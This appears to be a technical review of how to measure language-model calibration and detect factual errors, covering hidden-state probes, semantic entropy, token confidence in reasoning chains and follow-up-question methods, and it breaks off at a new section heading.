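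The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or written reasoning. Results from more than 650 experiments, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with this. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Tuned models were often overconfident.

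Calibration seems to depend on the kind of post-training. Training a model to imitate example answers uses the same loss as pre-training, while preference training pushes it toward replies that people prefer or that earn a higher reward. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained only to imitate examples stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version with added preference training did not. *Know When You're Wrong* found the same difference between versions of Qwen3-4B trained each way on identical data. However, its preference training on trivia and mathematics used an empty reply as the rejected answer, which is unlike ordinary preference data. Imitation training isn't harmless either, since Huang and colleagues found that it had already narrowed the model's choices before preference training widened the gap between the top candidates.

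An auditor can correct some of this damage from outside the model. The simplest method is to fit a temperature on labeled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses an open base model as the guide instead of labels. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.07. Neither method helps much if a model gives nearly the same probability to right and wrong answers, which happens after reasoning.

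### The last token after reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the answer token mostly repeats a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 replies per question from three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of the replies, whether or not the answer was right. On a test of common sense, the largest model's answer token had a probability above 0.99 nearly every time, but the model answered only 81% of the questions correctly.

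To test what determines the answer token, researchers took a question that a model had answered confidently and replaced its reasoning with text from another question that ended in a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The probability therefore measures how clearly the text indicates an option, and is only weak evidence of whether the option is right.

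The uncertainty hasn't disappeared. The overall probability of an answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning),

where the sum covers every line of reasoning that the model might write. If the last factor is always close to 0 or 1, nearly all the uncertainty is in which reasoning the model happens to produce. A model that would reach "Canberra" in 70% of its runs reports about 0.99 for "Canberra" in each of those runs and about 0.99 for some other city in the rest.

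Yaldiz and colleagues also found that models trained by imitation were much better calibrated than those trained by reinforcement learning, with an ECE of 0.06 to 0.09 on the common-sense test compared with 0.15 to 0.24. But the imitation-trained models answered immediately and the others reasoned first, so the difference could come from the training, the reasoning or both. When they added a penalty that spread the answer token's probability across the options after a wrong answer, the ECE of the reasoning models fell by up to 9 points with little loss of accuracy.

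Someone who can't retrain the model can score the reasoning instead. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removes the final answer for this purpose, on the grounds that its tokens can look confident however good the reasoning was. A common measure, which *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses with *k* = 20, is the average negative log-probability of the *k* most likely tokens at each step:

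C = −(1/*k*) Σ log P(*j*).

A higher value means more confidence because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the very low probabilities of the others raise the average negative log probability. With three tokens, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while an even split gives 1.10. *TERMINATOR* found that this measure jumps when the final answer first appears in the reasoning, which fits the idea that later tokens repeat a decision the model has already made.

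DeepConf averages this measure over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and scores the whole chain by its lowest window, so one low-confidence stretch is enough to lower the score. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) tested the approach on 8,000 chains from a small reasoning model on two mathematics benchmarks, with mostly negative results. The score kept falling as chains got longer, even within a single chain, partly because the lowest value in a growing set can only fall or stay the same. Hard problems also tend to need longer chains, so a low score may mostly reflect length. Any such score should have to outperform a simple count of the reasoning tokens.

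These methods need log-probabilities for the reasoning itself, which the main commercial providers hide. With a closed reasoning model, the practical alternative is to run it several times and count how often each final answer appears. These counts can rank questions by uncertainty, but they aren't necessarily calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on school mathematics, where the most common answer was right more often than its share of the samples suggested. The models were overconfident on competition problems.

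## How do probes read uncertainty from hidden states?

Counting final answers over many runs is slow, but it is often the best option with a closed reasoning model. Someone with a model's weights can use a probe, which is quicker. The probe can learn which patterns in the hidden states tend to go with mistakes, then score an answer from a single run with almost no extra computation.

### Building a probe

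The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Put questions with known answers to the model and save its replies. Most researchers have the model pick the most probable token every time.
2. Grade each reply as right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Save the model's hidden state for each reply, at one chosen layer and one chosen token.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the grade from the hidden state.
5. Test it on questions that played no part in the fitting.

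The regression multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, write it as

P(right) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, rescaled so that each of its numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training answers. The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. Suppose h has only three numbers, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, with weights of 0.8, −1.0 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.1. The total is 0.96 + 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1.71, and σ(1.71) = 0.85, so the probe estimates an 85% chance that this answer is right.

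Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize an average penalty. The penalty is −log P(right) for a right answer and −log(1 − P(right)) for a wrong one. This is the logarithmic rule from *Rewarding Doubt*, so the average penalty is lowest when P(right) matches how often such answers are right, at least on data like the training data.

A hidden state often has about 4,000 numbers, and researchers may have only 800 labeled answers. With more weights than answers, a linear classifier can usually separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training answers therefore doesn't show that the probe has found a real signal. The usual remedy is L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that it raised the average AUROC from 0.93 to 0.95.

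Lee and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over factual answers and over hallucinated ones, then scored each answer by its position along the line between the two averages. This single number had an AUROC of 0.83. When they removed that direction from the hidden states, detection fell to chance, but this was inevitable because a linear classifier has nothing to use once the two averages are equal. Their datasets supplied both the factual and the hallucinated answers, so 0.95 is probably higher than a probe would reach on the model's own mistakes.

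### Which layer and which token?

Probes usually work best on middle and later layers. Early layers have done little processing of the question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which may be irrelevant to the answer, such as a comma. Lee and colleagues got their best results at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found similar positions for Llama and Mistral but a later peak for Qwen, at layers 19 to 25.

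The exact layer matters less than this variation suggests. In tests by Lee and colleagues, always using the middle layer lowered AUROC by only about 0.01 compared with the best layer, and averaging probes from the five most promising layers did as well as using the best layer's probe. The layer still has to be chosen without looking at the test answers, because the best of 32 test scores will be partly luck. *PARALLAX* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing four depths, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, before any results are known.

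The choice of token can matter more. Many earlier probes used the last token of the reply, which in a full sentence may be far from the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the exact answer, the tokens that would change whether the reply is correct if altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". They used a second language model to find these tokens. The table shows the AUROC of probes at three positions for two of the models they tested.

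| Position of the probe | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

A probe at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes this probe as testing whether the model already has a signal that it may be about to hallucinate, and a probe after the answer as testing whether the finished answer carries such a signal. The early probe is useful for deciding whether to answer, decline, or send the question to a stronger model. But a language model computes each hidden state only from the text so far, so the state at the end of the question is the same whether the model goes on to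 write "Canberra" or "Sydney". An early probe can therefore measure uncertainty about the question, U(x), but not confidence in a particular answer, C(x, y).

### Early probes

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the 2022 paper that introduced P(True), also trained models to estimate from the question alone whether they knew the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes the work on truthfulness that followed. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the hidden states of true and false statements, and Marks and Tegmark reported that the two are linearly separable. Burns and colleagues looked for the same information without labels, but Kossen and colleagues note that later work questioned whether their method works.

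An early study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), found that hallucination probes did not transfer from one task to another. It suggested that each probe might have learned quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks would help, or that the tasks might have no signal in common.

### Training a probe without right-or-wrong labels

Kossen and colleagues try to avoid dataset quirks by changing what the probe predicts. Their semantic entropy probe estimates whether the model's answers would vary in meaning across repeated samples. For each training question, they save the hidden state from one ordinary answer, sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute the semantic entropy of those ten. They divide the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the cutoff that leaves the values within each group closest together. With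 entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the cutoff would fall between 0.3 and 1.6. Finally, they train a logistic regression to predict a question's group from its hidden state.

Training the probe requires ten extra samples per question but no answer key, so any set of questions will do. Once trained, the probe needs only a single run of the model, or just the question if it reads the hidden state before the answer.

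On familiar data, semantic entropy probes did about as well as accuracy probes, which learn from right-or-wrong labels. Their average AUROC ranged from 2.0 points lower to 2.8 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy probes were better on most tasks. On new tasks, semantic entropy probes scored higher in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They still did worse than computing semantic entropy from ten sampled answers.

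The probe may transfer better because the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. An accuracy probe may learn, for example, that the model is good at geography, which doesn't help it predict accuracy on medical questions. To check that their probe tracked uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

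Probes may still rely on shortcuts. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, the probe for Llama 2 7B predicted entropy very well even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognize yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for varied answers.

A semantic entropy probe also has the main weakness of semantic entropy, which is that it misses errors the model makes consistently. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" every time, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to associate that hidden state with certainty. An accuracy probe is at least trained on a label that marks the answer as wrong.

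### A comparison of 19 features

Researchers have proposed many elaborate alternatives to hidden states as inputs for a probe. Srey and colleagues compared 19 probe inputs under the same conditions, including hidden states or summaries of them, token probabilities, attention patterns, and combinations of these. They tested five models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters on seven datasets of short factual, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 questions, four fifths of them for training.

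The table gives the AUROC of linear probes for six of the features. The first column of results averages all five models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B alone. Small differences between the first column and the others therefore mean little.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset, five models | New dataset, same kind of task | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
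| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Top ten token probabilities, every layer | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Token entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The lookback ratio measures how much attention the model pays to the prompt compared with its own reply. Internal variance consists of just three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the token entropy.

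On familiar data, plain hidden states and attention patterns were hard to beat. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network helped mainly when the input was weak, and generally worsened results on new data. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, give further evidence that complexity adds little. They modeled how each layer's output depends on the previous layer and used how well these models fit as features. On MMLU, their best version beat a probe on the raw hidden states by less than 0.001 AUROC for each of four language models.

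A useful probe doesn't need many labels. For Qwen3-8B, Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labeled answers gave most of the benefit. An auditor could realistically label that many answers from the task they care about.

The averaged hidden state had the best AUROC but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.23 compared with 0.15 for internal variance. Each test set had only about 200 answers spread over ten bins, which inflates ECE somewhat, but an auditor who wants probabilities should still recalibrate the probe.

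### How the training answers affect the probe

The prompt used to collect answers changes the hidden states, and therefore the probe. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B to answer directly, to give one sentence of reasoning first, or to reason step by step. On two multiple-choice sets, the probes generally did worst when the models gave one sentence of reasoning, though the models' answers were no less accurate. Step-by-step reasoning recovered part of the loss, and the probes sometimes did as well as or better than they did with direct answers.

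They suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases with little information about correctness, while a long explanation contains more useful information, but averaging a feature over all the tokens dilutes it. Their attempts to confirm this gave mixed results. Using only the answer tokens helped some hidden-state features but badly hurt several features based on probabilities. On hard mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and its probes. Direct answers are a sensible default for short factual questions, but not for problems the model needs to work through.

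A probe's performance also depends on the quality of its training labels. Srey and colleagues compared automatic labels with a person's judgments of 100 answers from each of three sets of short factual questions. Labels from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, matched the person's judgments on 85% of the TriviaQA answers but only 55% of those from SciQ, a set of science questions. Labels from a language model acting as judge matched on 98% and 94%, respectively. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC on all three sets. The judge also labeled the test answers, which gives those probes some advantage, but its labels matched the person's often enough that this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

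A judge that works on short answers may fail on long ones. When the same judge checked claims from book descriptions, it labeled every claim in the sample as true. Srey and colleagues switched to another judge for longer texts.

### What happens on a new task

In the comparison of features, probes performed only slightly worse when moved from one set of factual questions to another, but much worse when moved to multiple choice or another new format. The AUROC of the lookback ratio fell to 0.55, close to chance. Internal variance transferred best for Qwen3-8B, possibly because its three numbers give a probe little room to memorize a dataset. The ranking of the features was substantially different for Gemma, so no single feature can be recommended for every model.

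The AUROCs below 0.5 for token entropy mean the ranking was backward. A linear probe with one input can learn little more than whether high values are good or bad, and this may differ between datasets. Srey and colleagues found this kind of reversal with single-number measures of the differences between layers.

In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) found even larger drops with an older model, Llama 2 7B, and a probe made of decision trees. A probe trained on SWAG, a test of common sense, had an AUROC of 0.78 on SWAG but 0.52 on reading comprehension and 0.55 on MMLU. Training on two datasets instead of one barely helped on a third. Adding token probabilities and entropy to the hidden states usually improved transfer, but sometimes the probe gave these extra inputs too little weight for them to help.

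Geometry can explain why linear probes fail to transfer between datasets. Before scores are converted to probabilities, a probe with weights w scores right answers higher than wrong ones by an average of w·δ, where δ is the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Lee and colleagues found that δ points in nearly perpendicular directions on different datasets. If w points along the δ of one dataset, w·δ will be close to 0 on another, and the probe will rank answers there about as well as chance. There may still be a weaker signal common to the datasets, which a probe trained on many tasks might find. Orgad and colleagues found that probes did transfer between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts, and concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

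### From short answers to long ones

Srey and colleagues also tried a harder transfer. They trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets, then used them on individual claims in long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects, without any labels from those texts. The table shows average AUROCs over eight subject areas for these probes, for semantic entropy with five samples, and for plain token entropy, which requires neither samples nor training.

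| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained probe, last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Pretrained probe, internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Pretrained probe, top ten probabilities in every layer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Token entropy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The best pretrained probes roughly matched semantic entropy at a much lower running cost. Token entropy did about as well, however, so these results give little reason to train a probe on short answers for use on long ones. None of the methods did well. The average for each model has a standard error of about 0.01, but results for single subjects were much less certain, and some were close to chance. (Srey and colleagues also ran the claims through a different model and used its internal signals, which sometimes worked equally well.)

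Training a probe on labeled claims from long texts helped only on claims from the same set of texts. A hidden-state probe for Qwen3-8B, trained with 256 labeled claims from one set of biographies, had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from that set, 0.65 on a second set of biographies, and an average of 0.62 across all eight other sets. Some of this drop may come from the grading, since the judge had reference texts only for the first set.

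### What the model registers about a name

A probe shows that hidden states contain a signal, but not what the signal represents or whether the model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal's source in Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognizable meaning.

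Researchers asked a model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some directions in the hidden states were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of name. For example, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The clearest examples were in the middle layers.

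Ferrando and colleagues then changed the hidden states to test whether these directions affect behavior. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. They used random directions of the same strength as a control. The interventions were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, so they are better evidence that these directions can affect behavior than of how much they affect it in normal use.

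The directions seem to work by controlling recall. To complete a fact about a person, the model first gathers information at the last token of the name. Attention in later layers then moves the relevant part to the position where the answer will appear. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced that attention, even for familiar names.

A different direction, measured at the end of the question, was more directly related to errors. In an earlier small Gemma model, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

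### When a false answer looks like knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model trained on little text about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. It may also wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together. The second error draws on a strong learned association, as a correct answer would.

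To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues had two models complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated if it was not. In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors (16%) were associated. The share was about 29% among the most popular subjects.

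They then tested how well several methods could tell each kind of error from right answers.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: associated / unassociated | Mistral 7B: associated / unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.89 |

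The same difference appeared when they trained Llama to decline questions it had answered wrongly. Training on unassociated errors led it to refuse 82% of new ones, while training on associated errors led it to refuse only 33%.

The result is a serious problem for probes, but the claim that hidden states reflect recall rather than truth is too strong. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their resemblance to right answers, which in itself makes the two harder to tell apart. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but found the same resemblance when they disturbed the hidden states directly. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance on errors where token probability was useless, so the hidden states must contain more than the strength of the association. Their last-token probe also used only the final layer, and a middle layer might have done better.

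Orgad and colleagues, however, found that a probe can sometimes pick out the right answer among a model's own answers to one question, even when the model usually gives a wrong one. Familiarity with the subject can't explain this, since the subject is the same for every answer, but the model could still associate one answer with the subject more strongly than another. *Too Consistent to Detect* provides further evidence, since classifiers on hidden states lost less accuracy on self-consistent errors than semantic entropy did.

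Cheang and colleagues found that probes trained on both kinds of error together still detected associated errors less well than unassociated ones, and the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. They recommend reporting results for the two kinds separately. In an audit, a respectable AUROC across all errors could hide how often the probe missed false answers about well-known subjects.

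## Which kind of access detects errors best?

Some probes on hidden states have reached AUROCs above 0.9, while methods that need only text more often score between 0.6 and 0.8. This gap doesn't reliably show how much access to the weights helps, because the figures come from different models, questions and graders, and most of the probes, unlike most of the text-only methods, learned from labeled answers. Wang and Zhang compared text-only methods with each other, and Srey and colleagues mainly compared inputs for probes, so neither study shows which kind of access detects errors best.

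### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, every method scores the same answers from the same model, and the same grader decides which answers are correct. The methods also use similar amounts of computation, because a method that sends 50 requests per answer has an advantage over one that sends a single request. Every method can learn from the same labeled answers.

Labels can make a large difference on their own. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 geography questions right and 50 of 100 medical questions. A classifier that sees only the subject of each question, and has learned from labels that the model is better at geography, gives every geography answer the same high score and every medical answer the same low one. The 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones make 8,400 pairs. The classifier orders 4,500 of them correctly and 500 incorrectly, and ties on 3,400, so its AUROC is

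(4,500 + 3,400/2) / 8,400 = 0.74.

A text-only method can predict errors by learning which subjects the model gets wrong, with no information about what the model computed. A probe can learn the same shortcut because hidden states reflect what a question is about, but semantic entropy can't because it uses no record of the model's past errors. If a probe scored 0.80 on a set of questions and semantic entropy scored 0.70, the probe's whole lead might come from the labels it was trained on. Training a text-only method on the same labels would test this. If that method scored 0.78, the hidden states would account for only 0.02 of the probe's lead.

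In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline built from features of the prompt, such as the question's category. That gap is smaller than the variation between test splits. The probe was more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, where its lead over a baseline using the prompt's words was 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that the model itself produces the refusal, so its hidden states must reflect it, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world.

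### Giving every method the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) meets most of these requirements, but not the one about labels. It tested 16 methods on 17 datasets with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every method scored the same answers, which GPT-4o mini graded, and the sampling methods all used the same five samples per question.

On the question-answering sets, SAPLMA, a probe trained on right-or-wrong labels, had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the model. The best method without white-box access had 0.71 to 0.77. The probe's lead was about 0.05 on two models, 0.04 on a third and zero on Qwen3-14B. Its lead was larger on tasks that required calling the right software tool, where it scored 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.70 to 0.83 without white-box access. On summaries, no method exceeded 0.70.

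Hidden states were much less useful without training. EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of repeated samples are spread, averaged 0.61 on the question-answering sets. SelfCheckGPT, which uses only the text of the same samples, averaged 0.67. MIND, which Li and colleagues describe as an unsupervised way to train on hidden states, did better, with an average of 0.77.

The lowest AUROCs in Li and colleagues' main results may be too high. Many are within 0.02 of 0.5 but none is below it, although methods that perform at chance should sometimes score below 0.5. Li and colleagues may have reversed any score that gave an AUROC below 0.5, which would raise the AUROCs of the weakest methods but make little difference to the probes.

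They didn't train any text-only method, so their results can't separate the value of hidden states from the value of labels.

### The same classifier at three levels of access

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on labeled answers from three open models. The white-box version used the model's hidden states and token probabilities, and a more restricted version used only probabilities and entropies. For text-only access, they had a different open model read the question and answer, then trained the classifier on that model's internal signals.

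Averaged over the three models and two question-answering sets, the white-box classifier and the text-only classifier both had an AUROC of 0.83. The classifier trained on token probabilities had 0.78, and semantic entropy had 0.71. Because the text-only classifier matched the white-box one, the white-box classifier's lead over semantic entropy is not strong evidence that access to hidden states improves error detection.

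The tie between white-box and text-only access is due to one model, Llama 2 7B. On the other two models, the white-box classifier averaged 0.82 and both alternatives averaged 0.80. The labels are also a concern because a word-overlap formula marked the answers right or wrong. Unlike an untrained score, a classifier trained on these labels can learn what kinds of answers the formula marks wrong, such as long ones.

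MMLU's multiple-choice answers avoid this problem. There, training on token probabilities improved on the best untrained score by only 0.01, and adding hidden states gained another 0.04. So hidden states do seem to contain something extra, but much less than the comparison with semantic entropy suggests. (The token-probability classifier also used the model's uncertainty about each word of the prompt, which commercial APIs usually don't return.)

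### Fifty follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, argue that a model's outputs can be better than its hidden states for detecting errors if one asks for enough outputs. Their method, QueRE, has four steps.

1. The model answers a question, always picking the most probable token.
2. A program adds a yes-or-no follow-up to the question and answer, and repeats this separately for about 50 follow-ups.
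3. For each follow-up, it records the probability of "yes" relative to "no".
4. A logistic regression learns from labeled answers to predict correctness from these numbers.

Some of the follow-up questions are about the answer, such as "Are you sure?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of the follow-ups, and many of those are unrelated to the answer, such as "Are you capable of generating poetry?" For questions with fixed options, the regression also takes the probability of each option as input.

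The table gives AUROCs for QueRE, for a linear probe on hidden states, and for the probability of "yes" to the single follow-up question "Do you think your answer is correct?" Natural Questions contains factual questions, SQuAD contains questions about passages, and the task in DHate is to decide whether a text is hateful.

| Questions | Model | QueRE | Probe | One follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
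| Natural Questions | Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 70B | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 70B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| BoolQ | Llama 3 70B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| DHate | Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | – | 0.68 |

Across all the Llama 3 models and datasets, QueRE beat the probe in all 6 tests with free-text answers but in only 6 of the 15 tests with fixed options.

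The probe was probably weaker than it could have been. Sam and colleagues trained it on the hidden state at the last token, using the default settings of a standard software package, and describe no search for the best layer. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe at the last token can do much worse than one at the exact answer. For the 70B model, the probe also had 8,192 weights to fit to 1,000 labeled answers. When Sam and colleagues replaced the linear classifiers with small neural networks, that model's probe fell from 0.95 to exactly 0.5 on CommonsenseQA, which looks like a training failure.

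QueRE also used many more prompts than the probe. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, a single follow-up question accounts for two thirds of QueRE's lead. A probe that read the hidden state at the end of that follow-up would have at least as much information as the probability of "yes". A fairer comparison would therefore give the white-box probe the hidden states from all 50 follow-ups. Without that test, the results are stronger evidence that asking more questions helps than that outputs work better than hidden states.

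QueRE may also have partly learned to recognize wordy answers on SQuAD, since an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, and the baselines didn't include answer length. It is unclear what the follow-up questions measure, because unrelated sentences used in their place, such as one about winds in an ancient forest, generally gave worse results but still helped predict errors.

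The advantage was less consistent on closed models. For GPT-4o mini, QueRE scored 0.68 on Natural Questions, slightly below the 0.70 for agreement between ten samples. It outscored semantic entropy by 0.73 to 0.55 on school mathematics and by 0.79 to 0.56 on programming problems.

The method is fast for the number of questions involved, because each follow-up needs only one token of output. With Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, asking all 50 questions took 0.89 seconds per answer, compared with 2.44 seconds for semantic entropy. Asking five to ten took 0.17 seconds and still gave an AUROC of about 0.90.

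### When the probabilities have to be sampled

An auditor with text-only access has to estimate each probability of "yes" by asking the follow-up *k* times. Ten samples for each of 50 follow-ups would take 500 requests per answer. Sam and colleagues show that with *n* labeled answers, the error in the fitted weights shrinks at a rate of

1/√*n* + √*n*/*k*.

Because of the second term, *k* has to grow faster than the square root of *n*. Otherwise, noise in the sampled inputs keeps the regression from converging to the right weights.

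Using sampled estimates instead of the true probabilities lowered QueRE's AUROC by less than 0.02. But the experiment covered only GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, a set of questions about hallucinated text, where QueRE scored just 0.59 even with the true probabilities. Chance is 0.5, so the score had little room to fall. The samples were also drawn from probabilities that the API had reported, so the experiment didn't use a text-only API. It is still unknown whether QueRE works well without log-probabilities.

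In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had models judge their own solutions to mathematics problems with "YES" or "NO". Using only the word instead of its probability lowered the AUROC by 0.14 to 0.29. Repeated sampling would recover some of this loss, but 68% to 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, where a few samples can't reliably distinguish one value from another.

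By contrast, the limit of 20 log-probabilities that APIs often impose changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001, because "YES" and "NO" were nearly always among the 20 most probable tokens. For yes-or-no questions, then, whether an API returns any log-probabilities matters more than how many it returns.

### Verdicts and hidden states from the same prompt

Gulati and Wunder also compared the verdict's probability with a probe, using the same prompt for both, which avoids the mismatch in the QueRE experiments. They tested three open models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH. The output score was P(YES)/(P(YES) + P(NO)), a form of P(True). The probe used the activations of 32 attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) at the position just before the verdict. The last column of the table gives the share of all errors that a reviewer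 would catch by checking the 5% of answers with the lowest scores.

| Model and problems | AUROC: verdict / probe | Errors caught: verdict / probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.85 / 0.88 | 26% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.87 / 0.86 | 31% / 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.70 / 0.81 | 12% / 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.82 / 0.91 | 20% / 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.85 / 0.89 | 16% / 17% |
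| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.70 / 0.86 | 8% / 10% |

The probe had the higher AUROC in five of the six tests, and its lead was largest for Llama, whose verdicts were the least reliable. It caught more errors in all six, even for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where its AUROC was slightly lower. This can happen because AUROC gives equal weight to every possible amount of review. If a share π of the answers is wrong, the share of errors caught, averaged over all review budgets from 0% to 100%, is

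π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC.

Gemma got 6.1% of its GSM8K answers wrong. If a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers and used the verdict score to choose them, 4.7% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. Using the probe instead would lower that to 3.3%.

The percentages for Llama on MATH had to be low because half of its answers were wrong. Checking 5% of the answers could catch at most 10% of the errors, and the probe caught nearly that many.

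However, the probe had the advantage of learning from about 7,000 graded answers per test, while the verdict score used none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would train the same classifier on the verdict's probability and other outputs. They trained a detector on seven surface features, such as the number of words and digits in the solution, but its AUROC on MATH was at most about 0.80, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for the probe. Labels and surface features alone therefore don't explain the probe's results, though a better text-only method might close more of the gap.

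### What happens to the ranking on new data

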